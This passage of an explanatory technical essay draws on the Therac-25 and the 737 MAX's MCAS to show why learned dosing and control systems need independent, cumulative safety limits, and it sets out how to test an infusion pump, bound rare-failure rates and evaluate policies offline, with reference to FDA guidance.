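The Therac-25 could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. Leveson, in *Medical Devices*, explains that X-ray mode needed about 100 times the beam current of electron mode, because a cone-shaped filter absorbed so much of the beam. If the cone was out of place, the patient received a far higher dose. The previous model, the Therac-20, had separate circuits that monitored the beam and mechanical interlocks that blocked unsafe settings. The manufacturer, AECL, left much of this hardware out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead.

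In March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays, noticed the mistake and quickly changed it to "e" for electrons. The prescribed dose was 180 rads, but later simulations suggest that the patient received 16,500 to 25,000 rads in under a second. The machine then paused and displayed a dose of only 6 units out of 202, so the operator pressed the key to proceed and the patient felt a second shock. The patient died of complications five months later.

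Leveson and Turner explain that the display showed an underdose because the beam had overloaded the radiation sensors, which then read low. The machine therefore limited only the measured dose. It had no circuit independent of the software that limited the beam itself and still worked far above the normal range. It also had no hardware interlock to keep the beam off unless the cone was in the right position for the chosen mode. AECL later added a circuit that shuts off the beam after a single pulse of excessive radiation.

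The Therac-20 contained the same software error as the machine in Tyler, but Leveson and Turner report that its hardware interlocks mitigated the consequences, and it injured nobody. Such interlocks have to be independent of the software. In *The Therac-25*, a retrospective written 30 years later, Leveson warns that software often controls the hardware backups still in use. One software fault could then both cause an overdose and disable the protection against it.

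### MCAS had a limit on each activation but not on the total

MCAS was software on Boeing's 737 MAX that pushed the nose down if the wing met the air at too steep an angle. It did this by tilting the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) describes the flight control system as an area of interest in two crashes. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed about twelve minutes after take-off in October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 about six minutes after take-off in March 2019. The crashes killed 346 people.

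Each activation could tilt the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees, about half its nose-down range. If the pilots tilted it back with the switches on their control wheels, MCAS reset and could activate again five seconds later. If a crew undid only 1.5 degrees each time, the stabilizer would be 4 degrees further nose-down after four cycles, although no activation had exceeded its limit. MCAS had no equivalent of a cumulative dose cap, which would have limited the total movement across activations and kept counting after a reset.

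MCAS also acted on a single sensor's reading. Investigators found that a replacement sensor on the Lion Air aircraft was improperly calibrated (Los Angeles Times, *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash*, 2019). According to the aviation website Code7700, most older systems that push the nose down to prevent a stall compare two sensors and stop pushing if they disagree. FAA (2021) lists the single sensor and the repeated commands after a reset as its first two safety issues. Fixing either might have prevented the crashes, but the two fixes cover different faults. If both sensors are wrong in the same way, comparing them won't catch the error, but a limit on the total command will still hold.

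Boeing relied on the pilots as the final safeguard and, following FAA guidance, assumed they would respond within three seconds. The Lion Air crew took longer. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* quotes the Indonesian investigators, who concluded that Boeing's assumptions about the crew's response were wrong when MCAS activated repeatedly. An international panel also found that the certification process had not evaluated MCAS as a complete and integrated function, according to AVweb's *Review Panel*. The redesigned system compares readings from both sensors and activates only once each time the angle becomes too steep.

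### Separate checks on a learned cooling controller

Google's data centres use two separate checks on a learned controller. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes neural networks in the cloud that receive readings from thousands of sensors every five minutes and predict how possible actions would affect energy use. The system discards actions whose predicted effects are too uncertain or that break the operators' limits. It sends the best remaining action to the data centre, where the local control system checks it against its own limits. If the learned controller still breaks a limit, the cooling system switches to a neutral state, and operators can take over at any time.

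Like firmware in a pump, the local check can keep working if the cloud software fails or a command is garbled. The designers also narrowed the range of permitted operation, which gave up some efficiency, but energy savings still averaged about 30%. Gamble and Gao's results show that a controller can be useful under such checks, but they do not report how often the local check rejected an action, so the number of failures prevented is unknown. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count this system as confirmed reinforcement learning, because it may be a form of predictive control, but the local check works the same way however the controller chose its action.

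In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) tested a reinforcement learning controller for three months each at a university and a commercial building. It used 9% and 13% less energy than the conventional controllers. It had 59 limits on its actions, which it could guarantee by considering only permitted actions. Another 24 limits applied to the results, such as water temperatures. For those, it could only reject actions that its model predicted would break a limit, after adding a margin for the model's uncertainty. It met these limits most of the time, about as often as the conventional controller. The building's own control system ran further safety checks and could change an action before it reached the equipment.

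Luo and colleagues found it very hard to choose specific penalties for breaking the limits on results, and impossible to guarantee that those limits would hold. The limits on actions sometimes conflicted, leaving no permitted action. Sensors also drifted over time.

The most worrying problem for dosing was that the model's predictions often depended only on the state, not on the proposed action. The old controller had rarely varied many of its settings, so the data contained little evidence of their effects. A dosing model with this flaw would predict the same drug level at 12 mg/h as at 200 mg/h, and a filter that relied on it would allow both. Such a model can still have a low average error, so Luo and colleagues also tested whether changing an action changed the prediction by about the expected amount.

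### Checking the pump

The finished pump should be tested as a whole, because a fault can arise anywhere between the policy and the needle. For most of the checks below, testers should replace the policy with a program that always outputs the pump's maximum rate, 200 mg/h. Otherwise, if the policy keeps doses low, the tests could miss a broken limit.

The first step is to measure what leaves the pump. With a fixed cap of 20 mg/h and a solution of 2 mg/mL, no more than 30 mL should collect in a measuring cylinder in three hours. The pump fails the check if the cylinder holds 33 mL when the log shows 20 mg/h throughout. If the pump's flow can be 5% too high, the software cap should be about 19 mg/h, because at a true rate of 21 mg/h the typical patient's drug concentration would settle at 10.5 mg/L. FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology*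 (2023) recommends demonstrating accuracy over periods no longer than the time between the controller's updates. For this pump, that means checking accuracy over each hour, since errors can cancel out over a day.

Testers should repeat the measurement for every unit the software accepts and every concentration the pharmacy stocks. Unit errors often show up as a factor of 60 (minutes confused with hours) or 1,000 (milligrams confused with micrograms). A wrong concentration is harder to spot, because if the software assumes 2 mg/mL and the bag contains 4 mg/mL, a command for 12 mg/h delivers 24 mg/h and still passes every software check. Manufacturers sell insulin at both 100 and 500 units per mL, so a mix-up can cause a fivefold overdose. If the pump scans barcodes, testers should also load a bag with the wrong barcode and check that the pump refuses it.

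To simulate sensor faults, testers can feed the controller false readings while a simulated patient responds to the drug the pump actually delivers. The table shows what would happen to the typical patient under the hourly cap if the fault persisted and the controller always commanded the maximum.

| Fault | Rate the pump delivers | Settled level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The reading is stuck at 6 mg/L | 96 mg/h | 48 mg/L |
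| The sensor cannot read above 8 mg/L | 58 mg/h | 29 mg/L |
| The software records a missing reading as zero | 200 mg/h | 100 mg/L |

In all three cases, the filter applies its formula correctly and logs no breach, even when the patient's level is toxic. The sensor that stops at 8 mg/L has the same defect as the Therac-25's overloaded sensors, and only a test with levels well above the normal range will reveal it. The firmware's six-hour limit would keep the level at or below 10 mg/L despite any of these faults, if it had applied since the start of treatment.

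The software should also reject readings that are too old or that fail to change after a large dose, then switch to a dose rate that doesn't depend on readings. The Omnipod 5 insulin system, for example, gives no more than the user's preprogrammed background insulin after 20 minutes without sensor data, according to a summary on Innolitics's website.

To test repeated maximum doses, testers should run the pump through an entire simulated course of treatment and interrupt it as staff would, by pausing it, cancelling doses and making small corrections. A failure would resemble that of MCAS, the flight-control system on the Boeing 737 MAX. Each dose would stay within its limit while the total climbed, perhaps because every interruption cleared a counter.

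A power cut can also erase the counter's record of past doses. A pump with a limit of 90 mg in six hours can then give another 90 mg as soon as it restarts. Two such restarts would let it deliver 270 mg in about an hour and 20 minutes, raising the typical patient's drug concentration from zero to 12.6 mg/L. A lost connection can also cause a double dose if the controller receives no confirmation and resends the command. Each command needs a unique number so that the pump carries it out only once.

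The pump also needs a time-out in case the controller stops sending commands. Without one, the pump could keep running at the last rate it received, even if that rate was safe for only an hour.

Once the real policy is back in place, testers should record the intervention rate, which is the share of proposals that the filter changes. A jump from 2% to 20% after a software update suggests a problem with the policy or its inputs. A rate near 100%, as Zhang and colleagues found with insulin, means the filter is effectively choosing the doses. A rate of zero may mean that the policy is cautious or that the filter is disconnected, and testers can find out which by deliberately proposing 200 mg/h.

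The results should include the highest drug level each patient reaches, with separate figures for groups such as people with liver disease, because the average can look excellent even when one patient or a small group is far above the toxic level. For example, if 99 simulated patients settle at 6 mg/L and one settles at 15, the average is 6.09 mg/L.

### Why clean tests cannot rule out a rare overdose

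A pump can pass all these checks and still have a fault that rarely causes an overdose. Suppose each run has the same independent probability p of an overdose. The chance of n clean runs in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

If none of n runs ends in an overdose, the 95% upper confidence bound on the overdose rate is about 3/n for large n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million therefore takes about three million runs without an overdose, or about 4.7 million if one of them ends in an overdose.

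The Therac-25 in Tyler had treated more than 500 patients before its first accident there. That record is consistent with an accident rate of up to 0.6% of patients. Even this bound assumes that the risk stayed constant, which it probably did not, because the error appeared only when an operator edited a prescription very quickly, and the operator in Tyler had become faster with practice. Leveson and Turner quote an FDA official who observed that the machines had run for thousands of hours without accident, and that testing was unlikely to find every error that depended on such precise timing.

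AECL's safety analysis put the probability that the computer would select the wrong mode at 4 in a billion and, as Leveson notes, gave no justification for the number. If that meant 4 per billion treatments, supporting the figure would take 750 million treatments without a wrong-mode selection.

Simulation results apply only to the patients and faults that the simulator's designers included, even after three million simulated courses of treatment. Repeated runs on the same patients do not count as new patients. If a controller harms none of six virtual patients over a million runs, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of patients it would harm is still 39%.

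Combining safeguards helps most with this problem when they fail independently. If a filter and a firmware cap each fail in one run in 1,000, and their failures are independent, both fail together in one run in a million, and 3,000 clean runs are enough to test each. If 1% of the filter's failures come from something that also disables the firmware cap, such as a shared table of drug concentrations, both fail together about 11 times as often.

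A proof can cover cases that nobody has tested. If the firmware always sets the pump to the smaller of the commanded rate and 20 mg/h, no command can produce a rate above 20 mg/h. This assumes that the code matches the formula, that the pump delivers the rate the firmware sets, and that the drug concentration is correct. A proof about the drug level also assumes that the patient's clearance is at least 2 litres per hour.

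Small details can break these assumptions. In Python, a failed calculation can return a special value called "not a number". If the code then takes the smaller of that value and 20, in that order, the result is still "not a number", so the cap of 20 has no effect.

A proof lets testers focus on its assumptions instead of trying to sample every possible treatment. But some assumptions occasionally fail. If one patient in 10,000 clears the drug more slowly than the robust cap allows for, the proof cannot show that fewer than one patient in 10,000 will reach toxic levels.

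### Testing a policy on past records

Developers often estimate from past records how well a policy would have treated patients, a method called offline evaluation. Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, reviewed 50 studies of policies trained on such records. Forty-five relied only on offline evaluation, and three included a human trial. Forty-three used records that had been averaged or filled in to fit regular intervals, such as four hours.

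This resampling can reverse cause and effect. Frost and colleagues examined records of 12,238 intensive care patients on insulin infusions. Staff who raised the infusion rate after a high glucose reading typically did so 14 minutes later. If both events fall into the same interval, the recommended method links the insulin change to glucose readings from the interval before. The high reading then seems to result from the extra insulin. Even with one-hour intervals, more than 70% of the reading-response pairs were at risk of this reversal.

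Frost and colleagues then ran a simulated trial with 30 virtual patients with type 1 diabetes, reserving six for the final test. The time between decisions varied randomly from ten minutes to two hours. They trained three algorithms on the data with its original timings and on resampled versions. When trained on data resampled to four-hour intervals, all three performed worse than the policy that had generated the data. Yet offline evaluation on resampled data predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times better than the policies achieved. Evaluation on data with the original timings was reasonably accurate. A developer who used only the resampled data could therefore have sent a policy to a human trial believing it was better than existing care when it was worse.

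The simulation may exaggerate the problem because its decision times didn't depend on the patient's condition, whereas real staff respond sooner when a patient deteriorates. Frost and colleagues averaged results from the middle half of 50 training runs. This makes comparisons between methods more reliable but leaves out the worst quarter of runs, which matter most for safety. They did separately report how often glucose became extreme enough to end a simulation early.

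All the policies had a cap of 0.5 units per minute, or 30 units per hour. They could therefore perform badly without exceeding the cap, and testing only the cap would not have revealed the poor performance.

### What the FDA asks for

The FDA's 2023 guidance covers devices that measure a patient and adjust treatment automatically. It is not binding, and manufacturers can decide where to enforce their limits. It suggests limits on each dose, on changes in the dose and on the total, including drug that has not yet taken effect. It also recommends fallback modes and logs that help investigators trace a failure. The device should alert the user if it stays at its maximum for longer than expected without reaching its target.

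FDA recommends testing the finished device under realistic worst-case conditions, including missing sensor data, pump failures and worst-case delivery rates. One option is hardware-in-the-loop testing, in which the real device treats a simulated patient. Manufacturers should validate the simulated patient against data not used to build it. For machine learning, FDA asks manufacturers to describe the model, its training and how well the training data represent the intended patients. The guidance contains no further specific advice on machine learning, and FDA recommends that manufacturers discuss the design and test plan with the agency.

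Section 862.1356 of title 21 of the US Code of Federal Regulations sets binding rules for automated insulin controllers. FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) applies them to controllers that calculate doses and send commands to a connected pump. Manufacturers must provide representative clinical data and show that treatment stays safe when a connection drops and when it returns. The controller must keep operating safely if it receives data outside the specified bounds, and it must record commands, confirmations, malfunctions and alarms. It can normally use only types of sensor and pump that FDA has cleared for the purpose. Its labelling must name the compatible drugs and, where appropriate, their concentrations.

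The rule lets FDA require manufacturers to collect data after a product goes on sale, to watch for harms too rare to appear in a trial. It does not set a maximum dose. When FDA authorized the first of these controllers in 2019, it warned that incorrect calculations and commands could still occur despite the reliability assessment, as MobiHealthNews reported.

The FDA still clears new products under this rule, including a Medtronic algorithm that predicts low glucose (FDA, *510(k) Clearance Letter*, 2026) and the Omnipod 5 algorithm, which runs on the pump itself (FDA, 2025). Putting the algorithm on the pump removes a connection that could fail. But if the cap runs on the same processor as the algorithm, one fault could disable both.
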